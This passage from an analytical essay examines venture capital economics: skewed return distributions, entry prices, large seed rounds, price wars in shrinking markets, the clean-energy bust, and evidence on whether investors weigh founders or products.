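The pattern seems to have lasted. In *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much*, an update with newer figures from Correlation, Levine reports that almost two thirds of financings still lost money and fewer than 4 percent returned ten times their cost. SpaceX accounted for most US venture capital exit value in the first half of 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

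Funds do seem to need their best investments. In Prencipe's sample, exits returned 1.16 times their cost overall after inflation, but would have returned only about 0.6 times without the best 4 percent. Few of these winners were as large as the one in the worked example, which alone returns 180 percent of the fund. The European exits that returned more than five times their cost paid back an average of 44 percent of the fund, with a median of 25 percent. A fund with winners of that size would need several of them.

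Some of the skew may come from how investors behave. Kerr and colleagues describe venture firms making small early investments, then putting more money into the companies that do well and cutting off the rest. A company that could have survived as a modest business may close when its investors stop funding it, and so be counted as a failure.

### A power law or just a heavy skew

Investors often say that venture returns follow a power law. In a strict power law, the share of investments that return more than *x* times their cost falls by the same proportion every time *x* doubles. *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (Othman, 2020) tested this on 1,808 early investments made through AngelList, an online platform for investing in startups. Among the investments that made money, the share that returned more than *x* times their cost was roughly proportional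 to 1/*x*^1.3. On that curve, 41 percent of the investments that reach ten times their cost also reach twenty, and the same percentage of those that reach 500 times also reach 1,000.

The main alternative is a log-normal curve, which results if a company's value rises or falls by random percentages over time. It's also heavily skewed, but extreme results are rarer. Suppose the median investment just returns its cost, and 41 percent of those that return ten times their cost also return twenty. On a log-normal curve, only 28 percent of those that reach 50 times would also reach 100, and 15 percent of those that reach 500 would also reach 1,000.

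Othman found that a log-normal curve fitted the smaller multiples closely but fell too fast beyond about ten times. AngelList's best investment had returned more than 100 times its cost, which would have been almost impossible on that curve. Prencipe's results are less clear, because a power law fitted the European returns only above 2.35 times cost, and other curves fitted them just as well.

AngelList's figures also include paper gains, usually based on the price in a company's latest funding round. Only 1 percent of the profitable investments returned 22 times their cost or more, so the shape of the curve at the top depends on fewer than twenty companies.

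The argument about fund arithmetic depends only on returns being heavily skewed, as they are in every sample. The exact curve matters more for estimating the average return. Statisticians usually add one to the 1.3 and call the exponent 2.3. If the power law holds for all investments that at least return their cost, their average multiple is (2.3 − 1) / (2.3 − 2), or about 4.3. With an exponent of 2.1, it would be 11. At 2 or below, the formula would give an infinite average and justify paying any price for any startup, but actual returns are limited because no company can be worth more than the whole economy. Since an error of 0.2 in the exponent can more than double the expected return, investors can't learn much about the average from a few dozen past investments.

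### What the skew means for choosing companies

Othman disagrees with Thiel's advice to back "seven or eight promising companies" that could each return ten times their cost. If 4 percent of investments return ten times their cost, as in Correlation's figures, a fund that picks eight at random has a 72 percent chance of missing them all. With 25 investments the chance is 36 percent, and with 100 it's less than 2 percent. A 45-fold winner like the one in the worked example is much rarer. Othman's curve implies that only about one in 250 profitable investments does that well, although many companies in his sample were young and may still grow.

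Othman also simulated managers who each picked ten AngelList investments at random. Investing equally in all 1,808 beat 66 percent of these managers before fees and 74 percent after, because most of the small portfolios contained none of the biggest winners. AngelList earns fees from people who invest through its platform, so it has an interest in this result. The simulated managers also had no skill, and Thiel's advice makes sense only for investors who can tell which companies will succeed.

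Kerr and colleagues tested whether investors can do this, using data from a successful venture firm that had invested more than $1 billion. They compared the scores its partners had assigned to each company when they first invested with the eventual return multiples. The correlation was only 0.1, so the scores accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in returns. Companies that did extremely well had received much the same scores as those that failed. But the firm had already rejected many other companies, and its partners may have been better at spotting bad investments than at ranking good ones.

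Other evidence suggests that some investors choose well. Prencipe found that startups which received larger first investments were more likely to go public and less likely to sell at a loss. He took this as a sign that investors could recognise promising companies, although the extra money may itself have helped. In *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, Jackson and Strebulaev (2026) studied more than 100,000 people at US venture firms and found that 5 percent of them had made 90 percent of the profits. When returns are this skewed, luck alone would concentrate profits in a few hands, but it would not explain why education and earlier work experience predicted investors' results.

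Investors who can't predict the winners can still pay for more information. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected value is $100, so nobody should fund it outright. Suppose a test has a 10 percent chance of a good result, after which the project has a 10 percent chance of success. The project would then be worth $1,000 on average and still cost $110, a gain of $890. An investor should therefore pay up to $89 for the test. A small first round can serve as such a test. To fund it, the investor needs to know only that the round will reveal enough to justify its cost, not that the product is ten times better.

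Dixon makes a bolder case for taking long shots. The best funds in the Horsley Bridge records lost money on a larger share of their investments than good funds did. But their big winners, those that returned more than ten times their cost, returned almost 70 times their cost on average, compared with about 20 times at the good funds.

But the worst funds also had many losses, and Dixon sorted the funds by their results. If some funds take long shots and others are cautious, the lucky risk-takers will finish at the top, the unlucky ones at the bottom and the cautious funds in between, even if long shots pay no better on average.

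### Why the entry price and the losses matter too

The more a fund pays for its stakes, the larger the exits it needs. In the worked example, the fund holds 15 percent of a company at exit. If later rounds diluted that stake by two fifths, the fund started with 25 percent, which it bought for $8 million at a valuation of $32 million. At a valuation of $64 million, the same $8 million would have left it with 7.5 percent at exit. If every company's valuation had doubled in this way, the fund would need $8 billion of exits and a $4.8 billion winner to reach the same target.

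In CFA Institute's *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (2026), Scott Shane argues that investors spend too much effort looking for outliers and too little on price and on avoiding losses. Shane is a professor of entrepreneurship who also runs a small venture fund. He imagines 100 investments of $1 million each. Sixty return nothing, 25 return 1.8 times their cost, ten return five times, four return 18 times and one returns 50 times. He gives the total as $260 million, but these figures add up to $217 million. The table uses $217 million and ignores taxes.

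| Change to the portfolio | Total proceeds | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | $217.0m | – |
| The same money buys 10% more of every company | $238.7m | 10.0% |
| Six of the 60 failures return 1.8 times their cost | $227.8m | 5.0% |
| 50-fold winners are 10% more common | $222.0m | 2.3% |
| 18-fold and 50-fold winners are both 10% more common | $229.2m | 5.6% |

Shane ranks avoiding losses first, getting a better price second and finding more outliers last, based on returns after tax. Before tax, a better price helps most because it increases the return on every company that succeeds, including the outliers. His ranking of losses above outliers also depends on counting only the single 50-fold investment as an outlier. If the 18-fold investments count too, finding more outliers helps slightly more than avoiding losses. Without the proceeds from these five companies, the portfolio would return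 only $95 million of the $100 million invested.

Equal percentage changes may not be equally easy to achieve. Shane thinks investors can learn to negotiate better prices but sees little evidence that they can learn to find more outliers. But a founder with several offers can refuse a low one. Shane also expects careful screening to remove obvious failures without excluding big winners, yet Union Square Ventures missed Airbnb because the idea looked bad.

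A ranking of US venture firms that Strebulaev built with Jackson shows how much ownership and cost can matter. SV Angel ranked 31st even though it had backed about 139 companies worth more than $1 billion, while Thrive ranked eighth with 47. Strebulaev explains that the ranking adjusts for dilution and subtracts what each investment cost, so a tiny stake in a famous company earns little credit. The ranking also gives extra points for leading rounds and for recent investments, so it doesn't measure returns alone. Rothschild & Co's *Growth Equity Update* (2026) notes that the ranking's data stop at 2023, before much of the rise in AI companies' values.

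### Very large first rounds

Entry price matters more now that startups raise more money at the outset. Early in 2026, more than 40 percent of seed and Series A money went into rounds of $100 million or more, according to Crunchbase figures (Fortune, 2026). Well-known failures among earlier startups with very large seed rounds include Quibi, a video service that raised more than $1 billion before an unsuccessful launch (Fortune, 2025).

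Bison Ventures, an early-stage venture firm, studied about 200 first rounds of $100 million or more from the past 15 years and published its findings in Crunchbase News. Pipeline Road's *Billion-Dollar Seeds Rarely Deliver Venture Returns, Data Shows* reports that about 1 percent of these companies had returned at least ten times the first investors' money. That looks low next to the 4 percent of financings that did so in Correlation's data.

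But only about 40 of the 200 companies had exited. The 1 percent that returned tenfold is two companies, or 5 percent of the exits, which is roughly Correlation's figure. The rate will stay at 1 percent only if none of the other 160 companies returns tenfold. If they do as well as those that have exited, large first rounds will look no worse than ordinary ones. Bison expected OpenAI and Anthropic alone to about double the number of tenfold returns, and Anthropic has since gone public. Because two companies could double the result, it is too fragile to support a general rule. Many of the older rounds also went to biotech companies, which need large sums for clinical trials and may be a poor guide to AI.

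Bison Ventures also has a stake in the question, because it would benefit if other investors came to prefer smaller, earlier rounds. In a press release, it called early investment in "10x, step-change innovations" the only way to build successful companies in its field.

The study makes a better case when it compares prices. It estimates that the first investors in OpenAI will make 30 to 40 times their money at the valuations projected for its stock-market listing. Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins each made more than 300 times their money on Google, and First Round turned about $500,000 in Uber into $2.5 billion, 5,000 times as much. Several AI companies now worth more than $5 billion also started with modest rounds, including ElevenLabs with $2 million and Cohere with $5 million. But the comparison leaves out the many companies that raised $2 million and failed.

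A high multiple on a small cheque also does little for a large fund. A $100 million investment that returns 35 times its cost brings in $3.5 billion, more than First Round received from Uber. A $5 billion fund that wrote only $500,000 cheques would have to back 10,000 companies. Its managers may therefore pay a high entry price if they believe a company could become enormous, because few other deals can absorb enough of their money.

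How much a company must be worth for its investors to make ten times their money depends on the price they paid. Discovery Loop, an AI research company co-founded by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, raised a $1.2 billion seed round in December 2026, according to *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026). The company was about four months old and had disclosed little about what it would sell. It did not publish a valuation, but suppose the investors received 20 percent of the company. If later rounds reduced that stake to 12 percent, Discovery Loop would have to be worth $100 billion for them to make ten times their money.

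## The case against funding cheaper products in shrinking markets, and the reply

A startup can become worth billions only if it keeps some of what its customers pay. Investors who decline to back a cheaper version of an existing product often doubt that the startup will do so, because rivals may match the low price. They have more reason for doubt if customers' total spending is already falling. Chen's *What makes Sequoia Capital successful?* reports that Don Valentine, Sequoia's founder, said most venture firms talk about backing the best people, while his firm looked at a market's size, how it was changing and the competition.

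### How price competition uses up profit

The simplest model of a price war is Bertrand competition. Two firms sell identical products, each can serve every customer, and customers buy from whichever is cheaper. Suppose two startups sell the same invoice-checking service to 1,000 companies and spend $20 a month to serve each one. If both charge $50 a month, they split the customers and each makes a monthly profit of $15,000. If one cuts its price to $49, it wins all 1,000 customers and makes $29,000, while the other makes nothing. The other can win them back at $48. Undercutting stays profitable until the price reaches $20, when neither firm makes a profit.

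That price covers only the direct cost of serving a customer, so if each startup spent $2 million writing its software, neither gets any of it back.

A large technical improvement doesn't protect a startup's profit if another startup matches it, because profit depends on a company's lead over its closest rival. The startup in the earlier example that made a $60 product for $6 earned $2,209 because no competitor's cost was close to its own. If a second startup gets its cost down to $6, the price falls to $6 and both lose their profit, even though each makes the product for a tenth of the incumbents' cost.

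Price competition is usually weaker in real markets than in the model. Products differ a little, customers dislike switching, and a company that can't serve everyone leaves some customers for its rival. Companies may also leave prices alone if they expect rivals to match any cut. The startup that cuts its price to $49 gains $14,000 in the first month. If its rival then matches the price, each earns $500 a month less than before the cut, and the startup's losses cancel its gain after 28 more months. A patient company might stay at $50, but a startup that has to show growth before its next funding round may well take the $14,000.

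### Why a contracting market is worse

Suppose four factories can each make 25,000 units a year. Each owes $1 million a year in fixed costs, such as rent and debt payments, whether or not it makes anything, and spends another $20 a unit on materials and labour. At full capacity, each unit costs $60. If orders fall from 100,000 a year to 70,000, a factory with idle machines gains from any extra order priced above $20 a unit, because a unit sold at $30 still contributes $10 towards the rent. Each factory therefore has a reason to undercut the others, and the price can fall far below $60 before a factory would do better by stopping production.

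A startup that hasn't yet built its factory needs a price that covers all its costs. If it can make the product for $45 and the incumbents' total cost is $60, it is 25 percent cheaper but still loses money when the price falls to $30. To be safe in a price war, it would need a total cost below $20, a third of the incumbents'. Investors therefore have good reason to ask for much more than a modest improvement in an industry with high fixed costs and spare capacity. The threshold is even harder to reach in software, where serving one more customer may cost an incumbent almost nothing.

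The price would recover if one factory closed, since the other three could make 75,000 units, but each owner would prefer somebody else to close. A factory that sells 17,500 units a year at $30 each loses $825,000 a year, but if it closed it would still owe $1 million a year. So it may stay open for years, until its lease runs out or its lenders lose patience, and a venture fund may need to sell its stake before then.

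The fund will also struggle to find a buyer. Incumbents are normally the most likely acquirers, but these are losing money. Any other buyer will pay less for profits that it expects to shrink. If the buyer wants a return of 15 percent a year, profits that grow by 5 percent a year forever are worth 1 / (0.15 − 0.05), or ten times next year's profit. Profits that shrink by 5 percent a year are worth 1 / (0.15 + 0.05), or five times next year's profit.

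Josh Kopelman, the managing director of First Round, wrote in 2007 that a market full of struggling companies was perhaps the toughest kind for a founder to pitch. The founder has to convince investors that the existing companies are bad but the market isn't. His example was online tutoring, where several venture-backed startups had made little headway.

### Two reasons why spending falls

Customers may spend less on a product because they want less of it or because it has become cheaper. If companies stop receiving paper invoices, they will buy less scanning software at any price. If a new program scans invoices for a tenth of the old price, companies may scan more of them and still spend less. An investor can often tell which is happening by checking whether unit sales are also falling.

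The effect of a price cut on total spending depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Suppose the elasticity *e* is the same at every price. The quantity bought is then *Q* = *A* / *P*^*e*, where *P* is the price and *A* is a constant that reflects the size of the market. Total spending is *P* × *Q*, or *A* × *P*^(1 − *e*). Dividing the price by ten multiplies total spending by (1/10)^(1 − *e*), which equals 10^(*e* − 1). The table applies this formula to a market of $10 billion.

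| Elasticity | Units sold after a tenfold price cut | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | $1bn |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | $3.2bn |
| 1 | 10 times as many | $10bn |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | $32bn |
| 2 | 100 times as many | $100bn |

The same price cut can therefore shrink a market by two thirds or more than triple it.

Elasticity rarely stays constant over such a wide range of prices. In the earlier example, where customers buy 100 − *P* units, they spend $2,400 at a price of $60 and $2,500 at $50, but only $1,600 at $20 and $564 at $6. The first cuts bring in many new buyers, but at $6 almost everyone who could want the product already buys it.

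Bill Gurley, a venture investor, used to ask whether a startup would enlarge, shrink or preserve its market, according to *The Market Size Mistake* (Tunguz, 2024). (Tunguz was relying on his notes and couldn't find the original.) The question is useful but hard to answer in advance, because nobody has seen how many people would buy the product at a tenth of its price. Tunguz, also a venture investor, was one of several who turned down Shopify, which makes software for online shops, because they thought its market was too small. By 2024 Shopify was worth about $90 billion.

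Harris (2018), then a partner at the startup investor Y Combinator, thought this mistake was common. He pointed out that Amazon began selling books online when few people used the internet, and that eBay's early market was in Beanie Babies, a brand of collectable soft toys. His examples are all companies that became huge, but they show that investors who treat a market's present size as fixed will miss some of the best investments. New prices can also bring in new customers. Andrew Chen gives the example of Airbnb, which offers both cheaper and more expensive places to stay than hotels do.

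### When the smaller market is large enough

A fund's return depends on what the startup earns, however much its rivals lose. In the earlier example, a $200 million fund needed one company to become worth $2.4 billion. If buyers pay 20 times annual profit, that company needs a profit of $120 million a year. The next table shows the annual profit a startup would make in a market that a tenfold price cut has reduced from $10 billion to $3.2 billion. Costs include everything the startup spends.

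| Startup's share of sales | Costs are 95% of price | 80% of price | 50% of price | 20% of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8m | $32m | $79m | $126m |
| 10% | $16m | $63m | $158m | $253m |
| 25% | $40m | $158m | $395m | $632m |
| 50% | $79m | $316m | $791m | $1,265m |

The startup reaches $120 million if its market share multiplied by its profit margin is at least 3.8 percent. A tenth of the market is enough if its costs are half its price. But if rivals push the price down until costs are 95 percent of it, even half the market isn't enough. Price competition is the bigger danger here, because that change in margin reduces the profit on a given revenue by 90 percent, while the fall in total spending reduces the revenue from a given share by 68 percent.

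A startup with no close rival would not choose to cut the price tenfold in this market. Suppose its costs are 5 percent of the old price. If it undercut the incumbents by a tenth and took the whole market, it would make about $9 billion a year, but with a tenfold cut it would make only $1.6 billion. So an investor should ask why a startup plans to cut the price that far. Customers may refuse to switch for a smaller discount, or the company may earn its money from something else, such as advertising. If the reason is that three other startups already charge the same, the investor should expect the price to keep falling.

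### Why incumbents let cheap products in

Clayton Christensen, a Harvard business professor, gave the best-known reply to investors who dislike cheap products. In his account of low-end disruption, an incumbent keeps improving its product for its most profitable customers until it offers more than many other customers need. A newcomer then sells those other customers a worse but much cheaper product. The incumbent doesn't fight hard to keep them because they were its least profitable customers. The newcomer then improves its product to win more profitable customers, and by the time the incumbent reacts, it may be too late.

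The elasticity formula helps explain why the incumbent waits. Suppose the incumbent has the entire $10 billion market, the elasticity is 0.5, and a startup enters at a tenth of the price. If the incumbent matches that price and keeps every customer, its revenue falls to $3.2 billion. If it keeps its old price, it can lose 68 percent of its sales before its revenue falls that low. A manager who looks mainly at this year's revenue will therefore leave the price alone, while the startup becomes better known.

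Version One, a venture firm, uses Craigslist as an example of low-end disruption because it let people post advertisements for free when newspapers charged for them. The firm describes building a product ten times better than the incumbent's as a different, rare way to enter a market. If the tenfold rule counts a tenth of the price as a tenfold improvement, then low-end disruption satisfies it, and the rule can't be a reason to turn down cheap products.

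Christensen's theory does more to explain how a cheap product enters a market than how its maker keeps earning a profit there. The first cheap seller can charge a little less than an expensive incumbent. Once the incumbent leaves or a second cheap seller arrives, the cheap sellers compete only with each other, as in Bertrand's model, where competition pushes the price down to cost.

### Startups that shrink markets on purpose

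Kopelman argued for deliberately shrinking markets in *Shrink a Market* (2008), a blog post he had first published about two years earlier. First Round was telling founders it wanted companies that could take five dollars of revenue from a competitor for every dollar they earned.

Kopelman's main example was the encyclopedia market. In 1991 it was worth $1.2 billion, and Britannica and World Book sold sets for more than $1,000. In 1993 Microsoft released Encarta, a $99 CD-ROM containing the text of a poorly regarded encyclopedia. By 1996 Encarta's US sales were about $100 million, Britannica's sales had halved to $325 million, and the market had shrunk to less than $600 million. By his count, competitors lost six dollars for each dollar Microsoft made. Britannica's door-to-door sales force, once a strength, became a burden because no company could afford to send a salesman to sell a $99 disc.

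If every printed set cost $1,000 and people spent $500 million on printed sets in 1996, these figures imply that they bought about 1.2 million encyclopedias in 1991 and 1.5 million in 1996. The average price fell by 60 percent while the number sold rose by a quarter, so the elasticity of demand was roughly 0.24. The true figure was probably higher, since computer makers bought copies of Encarta for less than $99 and gave them away with their machines. But it still seems to have been well below 1, the level above which a price cut raises revenue.

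The price then fell to zero. When Microsoft announced in 2009 that it would close Encarta, Kopelman called it an apparent victim of Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia.

Kopelman's second example was Half.com, a company he founded that sold used goods online. A reader could buy a bestseller there for $15 and resell it to the next reader for $15, paying about $5 in commission and shipping each time. By his count, four readers spent $20 between them instead of the $120 that four new copies would have cost, so Half.com took six dollars from bookshops for each dollar it received. That assumes all four would have bought a new copy at $30. If only two would have, the bookshops lost $60, or three dollars for each dollar Half.com received. Either way, Half.com's investors got an exit when eBay bought the company in 2000.

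First Round had also invested in Jingle Networks, which gave callers telephone numbers for free if they listened to a short advertisement. Telephone companies charged about $1.25 for this, and Kopelman thought Jingle could shrink an $8 billion market. Other investors, including Goldman Sachs, also funded Jingle. By October 2006 it had raised $60 million, at a valuation of more than $150 million, according to CNNMoney's *Jingle gets $30M, and the 411 on free directory assistance* (2006).

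The following year Google started its own free service, without advertisements. Kopelman concluded that Google wanted recordings of people's voices to improve its speech recognition, and he estimated that a billion spoken phrases would cost it only about $8 million. Jingle was taking money from telephone companies that couldn't easily match its price, but it now faced a rival that didn't need to make money from the calls.

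Craigslist is a stronger case for the reply. US newspapers' classified advertising revenue fell from $20 billion to $5 billion in a decade, and Jordan (2015), in *OfferUp*, blames Craigslist for most of the fall. In *What We Can Learn From Mess* (2009), Fred Wilson of Union Square Ventures cites an estimate that Craigslist's revenue could exceed $100 million that year, with a staff of 30. One of his partners doubted that its costs exceeded $5 million. On those figures, newspapers lost about $150 for each dollar Craigslist earned, although job sites such as Monster and the 2008 recession must account for some of the loss.

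A profit of about $95 million is a little less than the $120 million in the earlier example, and Craigslist kept growing. Chen later put its revenue at $700 million a year, with 50 employees. It could do this because readers attract advertisers, whose ads attract more readers. Many commenters on Wilson's post found the site ugly or frustrating but used it anyway. Wilson added that a friend had tried to compete with it through a social network called Tribe and had "failed miserably".

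Wilson wrote that his firm, Union Square Ventures (USV), dreamed of funding a billion-dollar company with only 30 employees but had never managed it. USV has since made the stronger claim that its best investments were in companies that obliterated existing markets instead of automating them. It names Twitter, the language-learning company Duolingo and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and expects AI to make such investments more promising. But USV picked these examples from its own successes, and the companies also offered new ways of doing things, so they are weak evidence about startups that sell the same thing for less.

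### Clean energy after 2006

In the years after 2006, venture investors bet heavily on clean-energy startups that hoped to sell cheaper solar panels, fuel and batteries in markets where buyers cared mainly about price. These startups raised $1.75 billion from venture investors in 2006 and more than $5 billion in 2008, according to *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016). Oil and gas prices had been rising, and governments were offering subsidies. John Doerr, a partner at Kleiner Perkins, said in 2007 that green technology was "bigger than the Internet".

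Investors expected this market to grow fast, so their losses are better evidence of the effect of falling prices than of shrinking demand. Between 2006 and 2011 they put in more than $25 billion and lost over half of it. Gaddy and colleagues calculated the returns on companies' Series A rounds.

| Type of clean-energy company | Example | Money returned per dollar invested |
|---|---|---|
| New materials, chemicals or processes | Solyndra (solar panels) | about $0.17 |
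| New combinations of existing hardware | Better Place (electric cars and charging) | $0.05 |
| Software, and devices that depend on it | Nest (thermostats) | about $3.50 |
| Finance for building projects such as solar farms | – | $0.25 |
| Other, such as recycling and energy advice | – | $0.20 |

Solyndra, Nanosolar and Miasole all tried to replace silicon solar panels with thin films of other materials, which they expected to be lighter and cheaper to make. While they were still working on their factories, Chinese manufacturers built so much capacity that the price of silicon panels plunged. If ordinary panels get 30 percent cheaper each year, a new panel designed to cost half as much as today's loses its price advantage in just under two years.

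Biofuel makers had the same problem with cheap oil. Amyris, which used microbes to turn sugar cane into diesel, went public at more than $17 a share, and by 2016 the shares had lost over 90% of their value. Gaddy and colleagues count a listing like this at its opening price, so their figures may overstate how well the biofuel companies did.

In other ways the figures may understate how well these investments did. Most of the companies in the data had neither closed nor found a buyer, and Gaddy and colleagues assumed that any company without new funding for three years was worth nothing. They also had to guess what share of each company Series A investors still owned at exit, and used 12 percent. A single success can greatly change the returns. Clean-energy companies first funded in 2010 returned 45 percent a year, but without Nest, which Google bought for $3.2 billion, the figure is minus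 23 percent. Tesla isn't in the data because it raised its Series A in 2004. On the day it listed in 2010, that round was worth an estimated 26 times its cost.

Gaddy and colleagues blame four features of companies developing new science. They took longer than the three to five years investors preferred, they needed hundreds of millions of dollars for factories, they had very thin margins, and large energy companies didn't want to buy them. The first two can't be the whole explanation, because drug companies also need a lot of time and money. Gaddy and colleagues think buyers explain the difference, since large pharmaceutical firms often acquire a startup before its drug is on sale. In their data, 6 percent of medical startups were acquired on good terms, compared with fewer than 4 percent of clean energy startups.

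That gap is small for how much it is meant to explain, and the nature of the product probably matters too. A new drug may be the only treatment for a disease, and a patent stops others from copying it, but electricity from a new kind of solar panel runs a fridge no better than electricity from an old one.

van den Heuvel and Popp (2022), in *The role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy*, used data on about 150,000 US startups and found no clear evidence that high capital needs or long development times were to blame. They point to weak demand and a smaller chance of very large returns. Startups that sold software and other digital products for energy did do better early in the bust. Later, though, they had no more successful exits than other clean-energy startups and raised no more money. This makes the high return on software in the table look more like the result of a few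 companies, such as Nest, than a reliable pattern.

*Misguided Policy* also argues that few clean-energy companies could return 10 to 20 times the amount invested, as a fund needs its winners to do, because their markets changed slowly and expansion was expensive. Price competition makes such returns even harder to reach, since thin margins keep a company's value low even if it sells a great deal.

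Weak demand and price competition are also hard to separate in this case. If customers won't pay extra for clean electricity, its producers can compete only on price. A law that made polluting more expensive would have given them an advantage that didn't depend on beating the price of coal or gas. In 2009 many people expected Congress to pass such a law, but it became much less likely after Senator Ted Kennedy died and a Republican won his seat.

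Van den Heuvel and Popp used this to test how much expected demand matters. Zhang (2022), in *Determinants of Venture Capital Investment in Clean Energy*, reports that clean energy's share of venture-funded startups fell from 4.9 percent before the change to 3.7 percent afterwards. Clean-energy startups that raised their Series A after the change were more likely to raise later rounds and returned more money, which suggests that investors had also become choosier. Falling gas and panel prices, which were making clean energy less attractive in the same period, may account for part of the drop. But one Senate seat can hardly have changed the technology or its capital needs much, so the result supports the view that investors were reacting to how much customers would pay.

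Governments tried to help by funding startups directly. Van den Heuvel and Popp found that public money helped attract venture investment, but few of the companies that received public money succeeded. They recommend policies that increase demand instead. The low success rate may partly reflect which companies applied, since startups that private investors were eager to fund had less need for a grant.

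## The case that investors back people and momentum instead

Investors may talk about the tenfold rule more than they apply it, if their choices really depend on the founders, early growth or the other investors involved.

*Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?* (Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg, 2009) describes how famous investors have disagreed about what matters most in a startup. The jockey is the team and the horse is the business. Tom Perkins of Kleiner Perkins asked whether a startup's technology was proprietary and better than the alternatives, which is close to the tenfold rule. Don Valentine saw a huge market for the network-equipment maker Cisco and backed it, although many other investors had declined because they thought the team was weak. Arthur Rock, an early investor in Apple, believed a great team could find a good opportunity even if it had to leave its original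 market.

### What investors said they look for

Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019) surveyed 885 venture investors at 681 firms between November 2015 and March 2016 for *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* The table shows which factors the firms considered important in choosing investments, and which they considered most important.

| Factor | Important | Most important | Early-stage firms | Late-stage firms | IT firms | Healthcare firms |
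|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 95% | 47% | 53% | 39% | 50% | 32% |
| Fit with the fund | 50% | 14% | 13% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| Product | 74% | 13% | 12% | 8% | 12% | 34% |
| Business model | 83% | 10% | 7% | 19% | 10% | 6% |
| Market | 68% | 8% | 7% | 11% | 13% | 6% |
| Industry | 31% | 6% | 6% | 4% | 3% | 9% |
| Investor's ability to add value | 46% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Valuation | 56% | 1% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 2% |

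The last four columns give the share of each type of firm that ranked the factor first. Almost half of all firms put the team first, while 37 percent chose the product, business model, market or industry.

But the survey's rankings don't show at what stage each factor counted. For each deal it closed, the average firm considered about 100 opportunities, met the managers of 28 companies, discussed ten with all the partners, investigated about five and made 1.7 offers. If investors reject ordinary products early on, the last five companies may all have good products, and investors may then choose between them based on their teams. In that case the product would matter a great deal without deciding the final choice.

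Personal connections also affect which products investors see. Professional contacts supplied 31 percent of the deals that firms closed, and other investors referred another 20 percent. Only 10 percent came from founders who approached the firm themselves.

Many firms did little formal analysis. Among early-stage firms, 48 percent said they often made gut decisions and 17 percent used no financial measure. Firms that set a required return multiple wanted 5.5 times their money on average. The average was 3.2 for late-stage firms and 7.5 for early-stage firms, which is still less than a tenfold return.

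Still, most investments return far less than 7.5 times their cost. If every success returned exactly 7.5 times its cost and every other investment returned nothing, a fund would need 40 percent of its companies to succeed to triple its money. Big winners are far rarer than that in the Correlation Ventures figures. Investors therefore seem to use the required multiple more to test whether a founder's plan is ambitious enough than to forecast returns.

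Gompers and colleagues got replies from 37 percent of the investors they contacted through the University of Chicago's business school, 24 percent through Stanford's and 19 percent through Harvard's. The response rate was 35 percent for the Kauffman Fellows, a selective training programme, but only 7 percent for NVCA members and 4 percent for people listed in a commercial database. The typical respondent claimed that their previous fund had been in the top quarter, so either successful investors were more likely to reply or some respondents overstated their performance. Still, the respondents' firms managed 63 percent of US venture capital, so the answers represent much of the industry as it was before the AI boom.

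### What investors clicked on

Another weakness of the survey is that it also records how investors talk. In *Attracting Early-Stage Investors*, Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017) instead observed how investors behaved on AngelList, which regularly emailed them about startups raising money. Most were angel investors, who invest their own money in very young companies.

Each email described the startup's product and how much money the startup wanted. If AngelList thought them impressive enough, the email could also include each of these: the founders' backgrounds, the startup's "traction", such as revenue or growth in users, and the names of current investors. Founders qualified if, for example, they had studied at Stanford or worked at Google. The researchers randomly removed some of this information, so investors received different emails about the same startup. Investors who saw nothing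 about the founders would assume that the founders' backgrounds were unremarkable.

The experiment ran for eight weeks in 2013 and covered 21 startups and almost 4,500 investors, according to an earlier draft, *Attracting Early Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2014). When investors opened an email, they clicked through to the startup's profile 16.5 percent of the time. Information about the team raised that rate by 2.2 percentage points. Information about traction raised it by 1.6 points and information about current investors by 1.0, but neither effect was statistically significant.

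The difference between 2.2 and 1.6 is small, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the team matters than that traction doesn't matter. Investors who had never made an investment responded to all three kinds of information, while experienced ones responded only to information about the team.

The researchers didn't vary the description of the product, so they can't say whether a much better product would have attracted more clicks than a much better team. A click is also only an early step toward an investment. Investors who clicked were 15.1 percentage points more likely to ask for an introduction to the founders, and about 3 to 6 points more likely to invest. In *Shai Bernstein* (Zimmerman, 2015), Bernstein described the experiment as a study of "the initial filtering process". He estimated that an investor might see 1,000 business plans a year and back two.

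### Whether the team or the business lasts

Even if investors choose people first, they may be wrong to. Kaplan and colleagues followed 50 venture-backed companies from an early business plan to their stock-market listing and, where possible, for about three more years. Only one changed its main line of business, but managers changed much more often. The chief executive from the time of the business plan still had the job at 72 percent of the companies at the listing, and at 44 percent three years later.

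Kaplan and colleagues conclude that investors should give somewhat more weight to the business, because they can replace a poor manager more easily than a poor idea. They found a similar pattern among the startups that listed in 2004, of which 7.5 percent had changed their line of business.

Deciding what counts as a change takes some judgement. One company started with an online system for very small payments and became a direct-marketing business that rewarded consumers with cash. Kaplan and colleagues classified this as broadening the business rather than changing it.

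A bigger problem is that every company in both samples went public. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that failed startups might also have kept their line of business while replacing their managers even more often. If so, a good team at the start would matter a great deal. Keeping the same line of business also fits Rock's emphasis on people, since the founders chose that business, and choosing it well may have been their main contribution.

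The study gives only limited support to the tenfold rule. Almost all the companies claimed to have a unique product, technology or service, but Kaplan and colleagues did not measure whether these were better than the alternatives. Failed startups probably made the same claim, in which case it wouldn't have helped an investor choose between startups.

### Whether startups that differ from incumbents raise more

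A more direct test of the rule is whether unusual startups raise more money. In *Measuring Founding Strategy*, Guzman and Li collected the early websites of 13,983 startups founded since 2003. They compared each site with those of companies listed on the stock market at the time, using software that represents a text as a list of numbers based on its words and their context. A startup's score was its average distance from the five most similar listed companies.

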